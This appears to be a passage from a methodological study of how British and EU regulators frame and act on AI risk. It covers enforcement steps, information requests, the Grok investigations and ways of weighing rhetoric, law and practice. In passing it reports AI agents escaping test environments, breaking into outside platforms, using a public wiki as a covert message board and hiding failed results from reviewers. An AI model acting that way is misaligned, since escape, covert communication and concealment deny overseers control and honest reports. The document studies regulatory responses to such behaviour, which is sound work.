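| 3 | Evaluation | Article 92 | The institute's tests, if the developer agrees |
| 4 | Formal investigation | Proceedings by the Commission | Investigations by Ofcom or the Commissioner |
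| 5 | Corrective order | Article 93: meet a duty or reduce a risk | Ofcom's confirmation decisions and the Commissioner's enforcement notices |
| 6 | Fine or withdrawal | Fines under Article 101; restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93 | Fines from either regulator; court orders that restrict a service |

Some outcomes fall between the steps. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), explains that the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue before it orders measures under Article 93, and can make promises a company offers in that dialogue binding. Coders should place binding promises at step 5, because the company is no longer free to abandon them.

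The numbers only show the order of the steps, so researchers should not add or average them. Thirty information requests would total 60 points and one fine only 6, even though losing 3 per cent of turnover is worse for a company than answering a request. It is better to report the highest step each case reached.

The scale also conflates how intrusive a regulator is with whether the company can refuse. The institute and the Commission might run identical experiments on a model, but a developer can refuse only the institute. Marking each event as voluntary or compulsory separates the two factors.

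Threats do not belong on the scale. On 11 September 2026 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told AI providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. The remark may have worried companies, but it counts as rhetoric until the Commission orders a recall.

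### What to record about each event

Each entry needs a date, a legal basis, a target, the risk addressed and the outcome. For EU information requests, most of this should be in the letter, because *Article 91* of the Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires a request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for misleading answers. But the Commission did not name the companies that received its first letters, so researchers have to reconstruct the entries from news reports.

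The risk is often harder to code than the legal basis suggests. In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 for failing to check visitors' ages on its website, which used AI to "undress" people in photographs. The risk Ofcom addressed was children seeing pornography, though the fine could be mistaken for a penalty for making sexual images of people without their consent. Ofcom added £5,000 because the company had not answered an information request, and a fine of that kind addresses no particular danger from AI. The Commission can also fine model providers for incomplete or misleading answers.

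Counts of enforcement actions need updating because appeals can change the outcomes. The Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2023, so a count that still included the fine would have been wrong until 2025, when a higher tribunal sided with the Commissioner on the main point of jurisdiction.

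### Why raw counts mislead

The number of cases a regulator opens depends partly on how long it has had its powers and how many companies it supervises. Suppose regulator A has had power over 10 companies for 4 months and has opened 2 investigations, while regulator B has had power over 1,000 companies for 20 months and has opened 40. B has opened 20 times as many investigations, but A's rate is 25 times higher, because A has opened one for every 20 company-months (companies multiplied by months) and B one for every 500. Actual differences in coverage may be even larger than in this example. The British government has estimated that the Online Safety Act applies to more than 100,000 services, whereas only a few companies build models powerful enough for the AI Act's strictest duties.

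A rate can also mislead when the companies differ in importance. One investigation of OpenAI probably matters more to the control of advanced AI than 50 investigations of small websites, so researchers should list the targets beside the rate.

Informal pressure is a more serious problem because it can lower the count of formal events. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers used when the dialogues are not enough. The Commission expected the dialogues to continue or intensify after August 2026. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices"), Virkkunen said the first round of requests did not go to every provider because the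 Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them. The companies that officials talk to most may therefore have the fewest formal events recorded against them.

Other contact is deliberately private. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and the European Commission promises in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) to keep submissions confidential. Interviews and published lists of ministers' and commissioners' meetings with companies can provide a partial check, but neither would reveal much about a technical call between engineers.

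The absence of fines is especially easy to misread because it sometimes means that a company has complied. The Information Commissioner issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap in October 2023 over My AI, a chatbot in Snapchat, because the company appeared not to have properly assessed the risks to children's privacy. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the Commissioner closed the case without a penalty in May 2024. Counting only fines would miss this case, even though the regulator got what it wanted.

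Little enforcement can also mean that the regulator is weak. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites research by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which Pour Demain and others argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check these declarations. The regulator may also be politically cautious. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) predicted that the new powers would add to existing tension between the Commission and American technology companies.

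Lack of time is enough to explain why no general-purpose model has yet drawn a fine under the AI Act. The EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, began to apply to the largest platforms in late August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, less than four months later, but issued its first fine, also against X, only in December 2025. At the same pace, the first fine for a general-purpose model under the AI Act would come in November 2028.

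If fines arrived at random at a constant rate of r a month, the probability of seeing none in t months would be e^(−rt). That probability falls to 5 per cent when rt is about 3, so four months without a fine cannot rule out a rate of 0.75 a month, or nine a year. Assuming a constant rate also overstates how much an early absence of fines shows, because a new regulator needs months to build its first case.

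### Dating the first EU information requests

The Commission first formally used its new enforcement powers in August 2026, when it sent a set of information requests. Sources disagree even on the date of the requests.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 August | The AI Office sent the requests, according to a lawyer who represents model providers |
| 26 August | Euractiv published its interview with Virkkunen, and a Commission spokesman confirmed the requests |
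| 29–30 August | Virkkunen wrote about enforcing the Act on LinkedIn |
| 1 September | The Commission told the press about the requests |

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August as the sending date. Virkkunen's interview supports this, since she said the Commission had used its powers for the first time "this week", and 24 August was the Monday of that week. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the spokesman's confirmation on 26 August. The Commission does not appear to have published a sending date, so the entry should read "probably 24 August, and no later than 26 August".

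The later dates are those of announcements. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) accurately reported that the Commission said on 1 September that it had sent the requests, and that Virkkunen's post appeared the weekend before. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gave the announcement date, 1 September, as the date the Commission sent them. Software that collects events from news articles could count one round of letters three times, and a study of August alone could miss it. Recording separately the dates on which officials took, announced and confirmed an action would prevent both errors.

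One round of letters to more than 30 companies could also count as 1 event or as more than 30. Borak and The Star give that figure for the requests as a whole. Euractiv gives it for the questions about copyright, and says only that some developers of the most advanced models were asked about security. Mätzler describes a general request with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. On any of these accounts, "30 actions on AI safety" would be an exaggeration.

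The security questions cover more than one danger. Virkkunen wanted to know how companies prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. The five-frame codebook puts theft by people under security and misuse, and a model stealing itself under loss of control.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

After the August requests, it was still unclear how the Commission would respond to the summer's incidents. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Cornelißen reports that in September the Commission would not say whether either company had received a formal request.

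The German news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (2026) ("AI attacks") shows that the EU AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information by 9 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report of 14 October, adds that the AI Office had first judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests are a clear move from informal contact to step 2.

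Journalists often described the requests for information as an investigation. Euronews and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both said that the EU was "investigating" the companies. That is fair in ordinary English, but a coder who relied on the word would enter the case at step 4. The Commission had not reached that step by 6 December, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

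The EU record from 2 August to 6 December therefore has three or four entries.

| Date | Action and legal basis | Target | Risk addressed | Step and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 24 August | Information requests, Article 91 | More than 30 companies, not named | Model security and copyright | 2, compulsory; replies not public |
| By 10 September | Tests by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency; no order reported | Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Probably cyber attacks | 3, apparently voluntary; findings not public |
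| By 9 October | Information requests, apparently Article 91 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Loss of control | 2, compulsory; Commission assessing replies |
| By 24 November | Further questions, possibly part of the October requests | OpenAI and Anthropic | Loss of control and weak monitoring | 2; no separate outcome reported |

The last entry may be a duplicate. On 24 November Uuk summarised a report that the Commission had asked the companies for additional information. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc mentions only the October requests and describes similar questions. Until a source shows whether these were separate requests, researchers should report "one or two" rounds.

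Reports that companies send to the Commission do not belong in the table because they are not regulatory actions, but they can help explain an outcome. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but according to Cornelißen it would not say when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported the incident "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

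Enforcement counts also depend on whether regulators learn of incidents. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters a stage of substantive enforcement"), quotes the MEP Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post". The Commission's scientific advisers fear that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. A fall in the number of cases could therefore mean that companies were disclosing less.

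### Whether the Act covers models under test

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to such activity. He thinks its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests, and that it would be a stretch to say a company had put an escaped agent into service.

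An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison helps explain why the Commission wants the power, but it is weaker evidence that the Act grants it. Article 55 gives some support, since it requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Earlier Commission guidance also says that a model remains the same model through different stages of development. The Commission could argue that a model under test is an early stage of one that the company later sells in the EU, and that the duties apply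 throughout its life. That argument would be much weaker for a model that the company never released.

Bloomberg's sources suggested a narrower case, with inadequate risk assessment during internal research as the breach. The Commission would then not need to show that an escaped agent had been "put into service", but it would still have to explain why the research exclusion did not apply.

Coders should keep these events in the record and mark the legal basis as disputed. If the Commission drops the inquiry because the Act does not cover tests, that will be evidence of the limits of its powers rather than of how much it fears loss of control. Its willingness to apply an uncertain power to rogue agents is already some evidence of concern. But the US Federal Trade Commission sent demands to the same two companies on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites, so the incidents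 themselves must be part of the explanation.

### Voluntary model tests in Britain and the EU

The AI Security Institute's tests are the nearest British equivalent to an Article 92 evaluation. In November 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published results from pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they did the same for OpenAI's o1. In the record, the legal basis of each test is an agreement with the developer, and the outcome is findings that the developer can act on or ignore.

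Those tests covered biology, cyber attacks and the models' ability to write software, which mostly concern misuse. In 2026 the institute's directors told Burnham about a model that hid failed results from reviewers, which is closer to loss of control. The institute may have changed its practice to match the change in British speeches. Or it may have changed only what it publicises, since it doesn't publish every test and was already studying loss of control in 2023.

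The EU has moved towards the British approach. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, and by September the agency was testing models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain was doing voluntary tests in 2024 and the EU, as far as its public record shows, was not, but by late 2026 both were. Practice has therefore converged at step 3, although ENISA is a cybersecurity agency and probably tests for fewer dangers than the institute does.

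Compulsory practice in the EU and Britain has diverged over the same period. The Commission has used its new powers at step 2, while Britain has no equivalent power over developers of advanced models as such. This gap will widen if the Commission begins compulsory evaluations. An implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets out how they would work. It covers technical access, including to source code, and the appointment of independent experts.

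### Grok as a matched case

British regulators use compulsory powers on AI products, but under laws about online content and personal data. To compare them fairly with EU regulators, researchers need a product that both sides investigated for the same reason. The best available case is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children, and four regulators opened formal investigations.

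| Date in 2026 | Regulator | Legal basis | Target | Risk addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Ofcom | Online Safety Act | X | Illegal intimate images and child abuse material |
| 26 January | European Commission | Digital Services Act | X | The spread of illegal content, including such images |
| 3 February | Information Commissioner | British data protection law | X and xAI | Use of people's data to make the images |
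| 17 February | Irish Data Protection Commission | EU data protection law | X | Use of people's data to make the images |

British and EU regulators both reached step 4, and each EU regulator followed its British counterpart by exactly two weeks. They also framed the images the same way, as violations of dignity, privacy and children's safety. A researcher who looked only at the AI Security Institute would miss the British regulators' actions.

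The regulators' powers still depended on the laws they enforced. Ofcom said it could not investigate how the standalone Grok service created illegal images, because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. The Information Commissioner could include xAI because data protection law applies to any company that processes personal data. If coders recorded only "Britain investigated Grok", their data would not show this gap in British law.

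Measuring change also requires an earlier case. Clearview AI is a possible baseline, since data protection regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, the same year Britain fined it. British and EU practice on privacy was therefore already similar, which is unsurprising because Britain inherited its data protection law from the EU.

A repeat of the Grok affair might produce a less similar pair of regulatory actions, because EU regulators could now use the AI Act's new ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent. Using a different legal basis would not mean that their view of the harm had changed.

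### Companies that apply one rule everywhere

Some researchers measure practice by what companies do rather than what regulators do, for instance by counting how many developers publish a safety framework. This can mislead when the same few companies serve both markets.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls one version of the problem the "Brussels effect". A company may follow EU rules everywhere if the EU market is too valuable to leave and making a separate product for it costs too much. Advanced models partly fit this description. A developer is unlikely to train one model for France and another for Britain, and it can use the same risk assessment in both countries. The Commission says that most relevant providers have signed its Code of Practice and are implementing it. British users will often benefit from that work even though British officials didn't ask for it.

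Suppose three developers start tracking serious incidents because EU law requires it, and two of them do so worldwide. The share of developers tracking incidents rises from 0 to 100 per cent in the EU and from 0 to 67 per cent in Britain. A researcher could mistake the British increase for a change in British policy. Checking the reporting requirement, which is the next part of the same duty, would help avoid this mistake, because the developers must report those incidents to the AI Office but have no matching duty to tell a British regulator.

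Influence also runs from Britain to the EU. If the AI Security Institute finds a weakness in a model before release and the developer fixes it, the model sold in Germany is safer too. That fix is not evidence of what the Commission fears, and researchers should be equally cautious about inferring the British government's fears from company behaviour in Britain that EU rules have changed.

Companies do not always apply a single rule in every country. In mid-January 2026 X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users. It blocked other ways of generating such images only in places where they were illegal. The worldwide restriction reached EU users before the Commission opened its investigation. Ofcom had opened its own two days before X's announcement, but several other governments were also pressing X, so one cannot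 credit the change to Britain alone.

Researchers can look for the source of a company's practice by adding to the comparison a third country with no relevant rule. If a developer adopts a safeguard in the EU, Britain and that country on the same day, soon after an EU duty begins, the most likely cause is the EU duty or a company-wide decision. If it adopts the safeguard only in Britain, after a British regulator has intervened, the intervention is the better explanation. Compliance documents may help, because they sometimes name the law the company is following. Whatever the cause, company conduct belongs in a separate record from regulators' actions, because only the regulators' choices can be evidence of how a government frames the risk.

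## Choosing between rhetoric, law and practice

A researcher who compares speeches, laws and regulators' actions may get a different answer about convergence from each. In 2026 British and EU leaders both warned about losing control of AI, while their legal duties for advanced models moved apart and their voluntary testing became more alike. No formula can settle which result matters most, but each kind of evidence suits some questions better than others.

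### The case for each indicator

Rhetoric is the closest of the three to framing, because people frame a danger by talking or writing about it. A speech can contain a whole frame, whereas researchers have to infer from a budget line or a fine what officials feared. Speeches are also frequent enough to show a change within months.

They are easy to make, however, and they bring rewards of their own. Pollitt describes a minister who wins headlines by launching a reform and has probably moved on by the time auditors find, four or five years later, that it hasn't worked well. But politicians' words can also be used against them. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* argues that demands for accountability and transparency put organisations under growing pressure to align their policies and practices. If Burnham cut the AI Security Institute's budget, his opponents could quote his warning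 about a tipping point. Rhetoric is most informative when it is awkward for the speaker. Von der Leyen described AI to French employers as an economic battle, and her warnings would have been better evidence if she had given them to that audience.

Law is public, dated and binding, and legislators usually have to overcome opposition to pass it. Its main weakness as evidence is delay. Negotiators agreed the AI Act's main terms in December 2023, so duties that began to apply in 2025 or 2026 are evidence of what they feared in 2023. A study of framing should therefore date a law by its adoption rather than its application, which is the relevant date for studying companies' burdens.

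Older institutions also influence what legislators choose. Pollitt notes that they affect how difficult and how beneficial every later reform is, and Holzinger and Knill expect less convergence where a borrowed policy would require major changes to existing arrangements. The EU governs mainly by making rules, so a new regulation was a more natural response there than in Britain. Comparing the laws each side adopted during the period leaves out differences that existed at the start, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

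Practice takes staff, money and goodwill, so officials are less likely to do it for show, but it is the hardest of the three to observe. Pollitt and his colleagues, studying audit offices in five European countries, found it far easier to compare what the offices said they did than to count how often each one used particular techniques. Practice also depends on capacity, time and events, so officials may be concerned about a risk even when there are no cases of them acting on it. When they do act, they may be following their own priorities. The institute's scientists, for example, may choose tests that reflect their own fears more than the prime minister's.

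As an invented example of what the difference in effort implies, suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a government is seriously worried about loss of control.

| What the researcher observes | Chance of this if the government is worried | Chance of this if it is not | Revised chance that it is worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech warning of the danger | 0.90 | 0.60 | 60% |
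| No such speech | 0.10 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Costly action against the danger | 0.40 | 0.10 | 80% |
| No costly action | 0.60 | 0.90 | 40% |

Action is stronger evidence than a speech that a government is worried. But when looking for signs that a government is unworried, silence is more informative than inaction, because worried governments often fail to act but seldom fail to mention the danger. The value of a speech as evidence also depends on the circumstances. After the incidents of summer 2026, even an unworried leader would probably have said something. If the chance of a warning from an unworried government rises from the 0.60 in the first row to 0.85, a warning raises the chance that the government is worried only from 50 to 51 per cent.

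### When talk replaces action

The table rests on the assumption that worried governments are more likely both to talk and to act. *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (Brunsson, 1986) gives a reason to doubt this. Organisations need support from groups that want incompatible things, and they can win it by satisfying one group with talk, another with decisions and another with what they produce.

His clearest example is a Swedish city whose voters wanted many large investments when it could afford only one. Before an election, leading politicians ranked a new school first among 44 projects and promised to build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked it second to last. A month later, they adopted a budget that left out the school and included four other projects. They built only one, a new town hall. In less than a year, they had supported many different interests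 while paying for a single building.

Brunsson suggests that talk can even make it easier to act in the opposite direction, by serving as a "compensating ideology". He points out that the most extensive nationalisation of Swedish industry took place under a liberal government that had come to power after 44 years of socialist rule. *Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency* develops a related idea, "reverse coupling", in which organisations compensate for their ambitious talk by taking actions that counteract it.

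If Brunsson is right, agreement in words could even be a sign of shared inaction. A British prime minister might warn about AI more loudly because he has no bill to offer, and a Commission president might praise guardrails more warmly while her officials postpone some of them. Their speeches would then converge because both had audiences to reassure. This could happen without anyone lying. Brunsson notes that talk and action easily become inconsistent when different departments handle them, and Pollitt adds that the people who announce a reform may not have foreseen how difficult it would be.

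The trouble with this theory is that it can explain almost any gap between words and deeds, including one that exists only because legislation is slow. The order of events helps to separate the possibilities:

- **Sincere concern with a delay:** talk comes first, and action follows once officials have the money, staff or powers.
- **Compensation:** talk increases as action stalls or goes into reverse, especially in front of people who wanted the action.
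- **Legitimation:** officials act first, and politicians then describe and defend what they have done. The term is Brunsson's.

Researchers should apply this test to each instrument separately, because the same speech can be backed by funding and still compensate for a missing law. The Treasury announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute five weeks before Burnham's statement, and this resembles legitimation. Ministers promised a bill on powerful models in 2024 but have not introduced it. That fits compensation better, although it could also be a long delay.

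### Shared goals, different instruments

Governments can also sincerely state similar aims and still pass different laws. Howlett and Rayner (2006) studied how governments manage forests and fisheries in *Convergence and Divergence in ‘New Governance’ Arrangements*. They found "limited convergence" in general aims and ideas, but significant divergence in the tools governments created to pursue them. The impetus for the new arrangements was international, but neither international law nor competitive advantage pushed governments towards the same tools, so the choice depended largely on the capacity of public bodies and private groups in each country.

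Later writers have sometimes overstated this finding. Faveri and Bhasin cite it as showing that countries may agree on broad goals but "diverge completely" on how to achieve them, and they see the same pattern in AI. Nearly all the national strategies they coded endorsed ethical AI, but fewer than 30 focused on legislation and regulation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both figures come from strategies and so don't compare what governments say with what they do. A strategy may also omit regulation because the government handles it elsewhere, as EU members can by relying on the AI Act.

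Howlett and Rayner's finding means that agreement between Britain and the EU about a danger is a poor predictor of similar laws. It also offers an innocent explanation for agreement without similar laws, a pattern Brunsson would treat with suspicion. Analysts can choose between these explanations by checking whether each government acts on the danger with the tools it has. If one funds testers and the other questions developers, they are probably pursuing a similar goal by different means. If neither does anything, their agreement may be only talk.

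Two governments can therefore fear the same risk but choose different policies, so converging framings and converging policies are separate findings. All four combinations are possible, as these hypothetical cases show.

| | Policies grow more alike | Policies grow apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Framings grow more alike** | Both come to fear loss of control, and both require tests of advanced models | Both come to fear loss of control, but one funds public testers and the other regulates developers |
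| **Framings grow apart** | Both require incident reports, one to catch criminals and the other to protect people's rights | One fears catastrophe and restricts developers, while the other fears falling behind and subsidises them |

Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, give another reason why shared fears may not produce shared laws. Governments that want the same environmental policy may each hold back, hoping to benefit from the others' efforts without making any themselves. That is one reason they sign treaties, which commit everyone at once. Britain and the EU could likewise both want developers to slow down, with neither wanting to be the first to require it. Burnham's preference for an international agreement fits this explanation, although it also fits a government that would rather not legislate.

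Entman's definition of a frame includes the remedies that a text promotes, not the policies that a government adopts, so governments with different policies do not necessarily have different framings. Two governments may recommend the same remedy, but one may lack the power or the votes to adopt it. Coders should therefore score the diagnosis (the problem, its cause and why it matters), the recommended remedy and the adopted policy separately. British ministers would differ in framing if they argued that binding rules on developers were wrong in principle, but only in policy if they argued for such rules and could not get them through Parliament.

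### Letting the question decide

The most useful indicator depends on what someone wants to know.

| Question | Leading indicator | Best check on it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the two governments describe the same dangers? | Matched speeches and strategies | Whether the language survives a change of audience and the passing of a crisis |
| Will a developer face similar duties in both places? | Laws in force | Whether regulators enforce them |
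| Could the two testing bodies share work? | The tests they run | Whether their mandates and confidentiality rules allow it |
| Does either government give the danger priority over other aims? | Spending and staff time | Whether ministers had a real choice about the money |
| Could negotiators agree on a binding treaty? | The remedies each side recommends | Whether either would have to change its existing law |

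Researchers should give rhetoric the most weight when judging whether risk framings are converging, because it is the only indicator that measures framing directly. Law and practice help show how seriously to take the rhetoric. They should not reverse the finding by themselves, since governments that fear the same danger may choose different policy instruments. But if a government keeps warning of a danger while cutting work on it, despite having the money and power to continue, researchers should doubt that its speeches reflect its priorities.

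A diplomat and a company's lawyer could read the same evidence and correctly reach opposite conclusions about convergence. The diplomat might find it easier to draft a joint statement in 2026 than in 2023, while the lawyer might find it harder to write one compliance plan for both markets.

### One score or three results

Some researchers may prefer to combine the indicators into one score. As an example, the invented figures below give the distances between two governments on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible).

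| Indicator | 2023 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhetoric | .5 | .2 | −.3 |
| Law | .3 | .6 | +.3 |
| Practice | .4 | .3 | −.1 |

A composite score multiplies each distance by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, the score falls from .40 to .37, which indicates convergence. If law has half the weight and rhetoric and practice have a quarter each, the score rises from .375 to .425, which indicates divergence. When rhetoric and practice share the remaining weight equally, the result changes from convergence to divergence once law's weight reaches 40 per cent. Choosing 45 per cent for law instead of 35 would therefore reverse the result, and few people could justify that choice.

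Other ways of combining the results give still more answers. Gilardi (2012), in *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence*, describes several rules for deciding whether one government has moved closer to another on a policy with more than one dimension. One rule counts any movement closer on at least one dimension, so the example above would be convergence. A stricter rule also requires that they move further apart on none, so it would not. A third treats the dimensions as coordinates and measures the straight-line distance:

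D = √(rhetoric² + law² + practice²)

This falls from .707 to .700, which is hardly any change.

Fixing the weights in advance does not solve the problem, because the scales matter as much as the weights. Suppose the researcher had used a longer legal checklist that added many items on which the two governments already agreed, and this halved the legal distances to .15 and .30. The score that gives law half the weight would fall from .30 to .275, changing the verdict from divergence to convergence even though the laws and the weights were the same. There is no obvious way to compare a tenth of the distance in speeches with a tenth of the distance in statutes.

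A single index lets researchers rank dozens of countries, and its fixed formula stops them from emphasising whichever of three results they like best. An index also makes sense when its weights come from a real decision. For example, a developer who knows what each difference between two markets would cost could weight the differences by cost.

For two governments, it is better to report rhetoric, law and practice separately than to combine them into one score. A sentence such as "Their speeches and practice have grown more alike, and their laws less alike" gives the result with little loss of detail. An average can hide a large legal difference behind similar speeches, even though a company operating in both countries has to comply with both laws. A researcher who has to publish a score should print the three distances beside it and say which weights would reverse the conclusion. The equal-weight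 score in this example fell by only .03, which could easily be smaller than the measurement error.

### Convergence or a common shock

Even a clear finding of convergence does not show what caused it. Holzinger and Knill recall that Colin Bennett, in *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?* (1991), warned against assuming that similar policies in different countries must have a cause that crosses borders. They compare governments that respond separately to the same problem to people who open their umbrellas at the same time in a rainstorm. Governments may likewise have responded separately to the AI incidents of 2026.

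Holzinger and Knill distinguish five causes, each of which should leave different traces.

| Cause | How it produces similarity | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Imposition | A more powerful government or institution forces the change | A demand or condition that came before it |
| International harmonisation | Both sides comply with the same legal obligation | A ratified treaty, followed by matching domestic rules |
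| Regulatory competition | Each side adjusts its rules to keep or attract business | Threats to relocate, and officials who cite rules elsewhere as a cost |
| Transnational communication | Governments learn from or copy one another, solve problems together or follow an international body's advice | Meetings, citations and shared wording that came before the change |
| Independent problem-solving | Each side responds separately to the same problem | Similar changes in many countries at about the same time |

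Bennett lists four causes of convergence: emulation, networks of experts and officials, harmonisation, and "penetration", in which outside actors push governments to conform. His main examples of such actors are multinational businesses. Holzinger and Knill reject that use of the term because companies cannot force governments to do anything, and they count such pressure as part of regulatory competition. Bennett's category is still useful for AI because the same few developers talk to both governments.

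Strictly speaking, governments solve a problem independently only if they know nothing of each other's choices. British and EU officials follow each other's work closely, so it is more realistic to ask how much of the change would have happened even if they had not.

One test is whether Britain and the EU also moved closer to third countries. In this invented example, the distance between Britain and the EU falls by 0.20 after the incidents.

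| Pair | Before | After, if the shock explains everything | After, if the change is specific to Britain and the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the EU | .30 | .10 | .10 |
| Britain and a third country | .35 | .15 | .35 |
| The EU and a third country | .35 | .15 | .35 |

Subtracting the average fall in the lower two rows from the fall in the first row leaves 0 in one case and .20 in the other. Real results would probably lie between the two, since an American regulator also reacted to the incidents.

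The test works only if the third country was not copying Britain or the EU. Gilardi traces this difficulty to an anthropology meeting in 1889, where Francis Galton pointed out that the customs of different societies might all descend from a single model and so count as one observation. Using several third countries helps, especially if some have little contact with British or EU officials. Looking at a danger the incidents did not involve also helps. If Britain and the EU also moved closer on discrimination, escaped AI agents are an unlikely explanation.

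Reactions to a shock should come suddenly, while learning usually takes longer. Holzinger and colleagues expected communication between governments to have more effect the longer they had belonged to the same institutions. They tested this on environmental policies in industrialised countries, controlling for domestic factors such as income and pollution. They found that international harmonisation was the main cause of convergence between 1970 and 2000, that communication also contributed considerably, and that regulatory competition seemed to play no role. Two jurisdictions over four years provide too little data for such an analysis, but the difference in speed is still a useful clue.

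The order of two speeches is weaker evidence. Von der Leyen spoke about ten weeks before Burnham, but she gives her address every September and he was answering a committee, so their schedules could explain the gap.

The best evidence of influence is a document in which one government uses the other's work. Gilardi recounts a case from a study of national tax blacklists, in which Venezuela copied Mexico's legislation so closely that the Venezuelan text mentioned the wishes of the Mexican legislature. The Mexican list included Venezuela, so Venezuela blacklisted itself. Most borrowing is harder to spot. Another study he describes found that legislators in Washington State borrowed general ideas from EU environmental law more than its details. A search for matching phrases would miss that kind of influence, but interviews and early drafts are more likely to reveal it.

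A citation can also mislead. Bennett observed that governments sometimes copy others to justify conclusions they have already reached. Researchers should therefore check whether officials knew of the foreign example before they decided.

Countries that frame AI risk similarly because of a common shock have still converged, but their framings are less likely to stay similar through an uneventful year than framings based on shared testing and reporting practices.

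### A procedure for future studies

Because so many choices are defensible, analysts can easily protect a conclusion from any evidence. Someone who believes framings are converging can point to similar speeches, then dismiss diverging laws as a difference in policy instruments and diverging practice as a lack of staff. A sceptic can dismiss every similar speech as hypocrisy. Neither has said what would change their mind, so analysts should make the important choices before they see the results.

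1. **Write the question in one sentence.** Specify the governments, the officials or bodies that speak and act for them, the danger and the period.
2. **Choose the leading indicator.** Decide which results from the other indicators would qualify the finding, and which would cast doubt on it.
3. **List the evidence.** Fix the codebook, the documents to match, the legal checklist and the types of regulatory action to count.
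4. **Set the dates.** Choose a start, an end and the alternative periods to report.
5. **Set the thresholds.** For speeches, this could be a change of .05 in the gap between two shares. For law, it should be a number of duties, since a count of statutory duties has no sampling error.
6. **Choose the comparisons.** Pick third countries and at least one unrelated danger for testing whether a common shock explains the change.
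7. **State what would count against convergence.**
8. **Publish the plan with a date on it before anyone starts coding.**
9. **Report every indicator separately.** Explain any departure from the plan, and discuss causes only after establishing whether there was a change to explain.

The seventh step needs the most care. Suppose the question is whether the British and EU executives now devote more similar shares of their risk passages to loss of control. With a threshold of .05, the plan could interpret the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the gap between those shares as follows.

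| Where the whole interval lies | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Below −.05 | Convergence |
| Between −.05 and .05 | No meaningful change, which counts against convergence |
| Above .05 | Divergence, which counts against convergence |
| Across either threshold | Unresolved |

The plan should also say that a finding of convergence fails if leaving out any one document makes it disappear. If the countries moved as much towards third countries as towards each other, that would count against mutual influence, but not against convergence.

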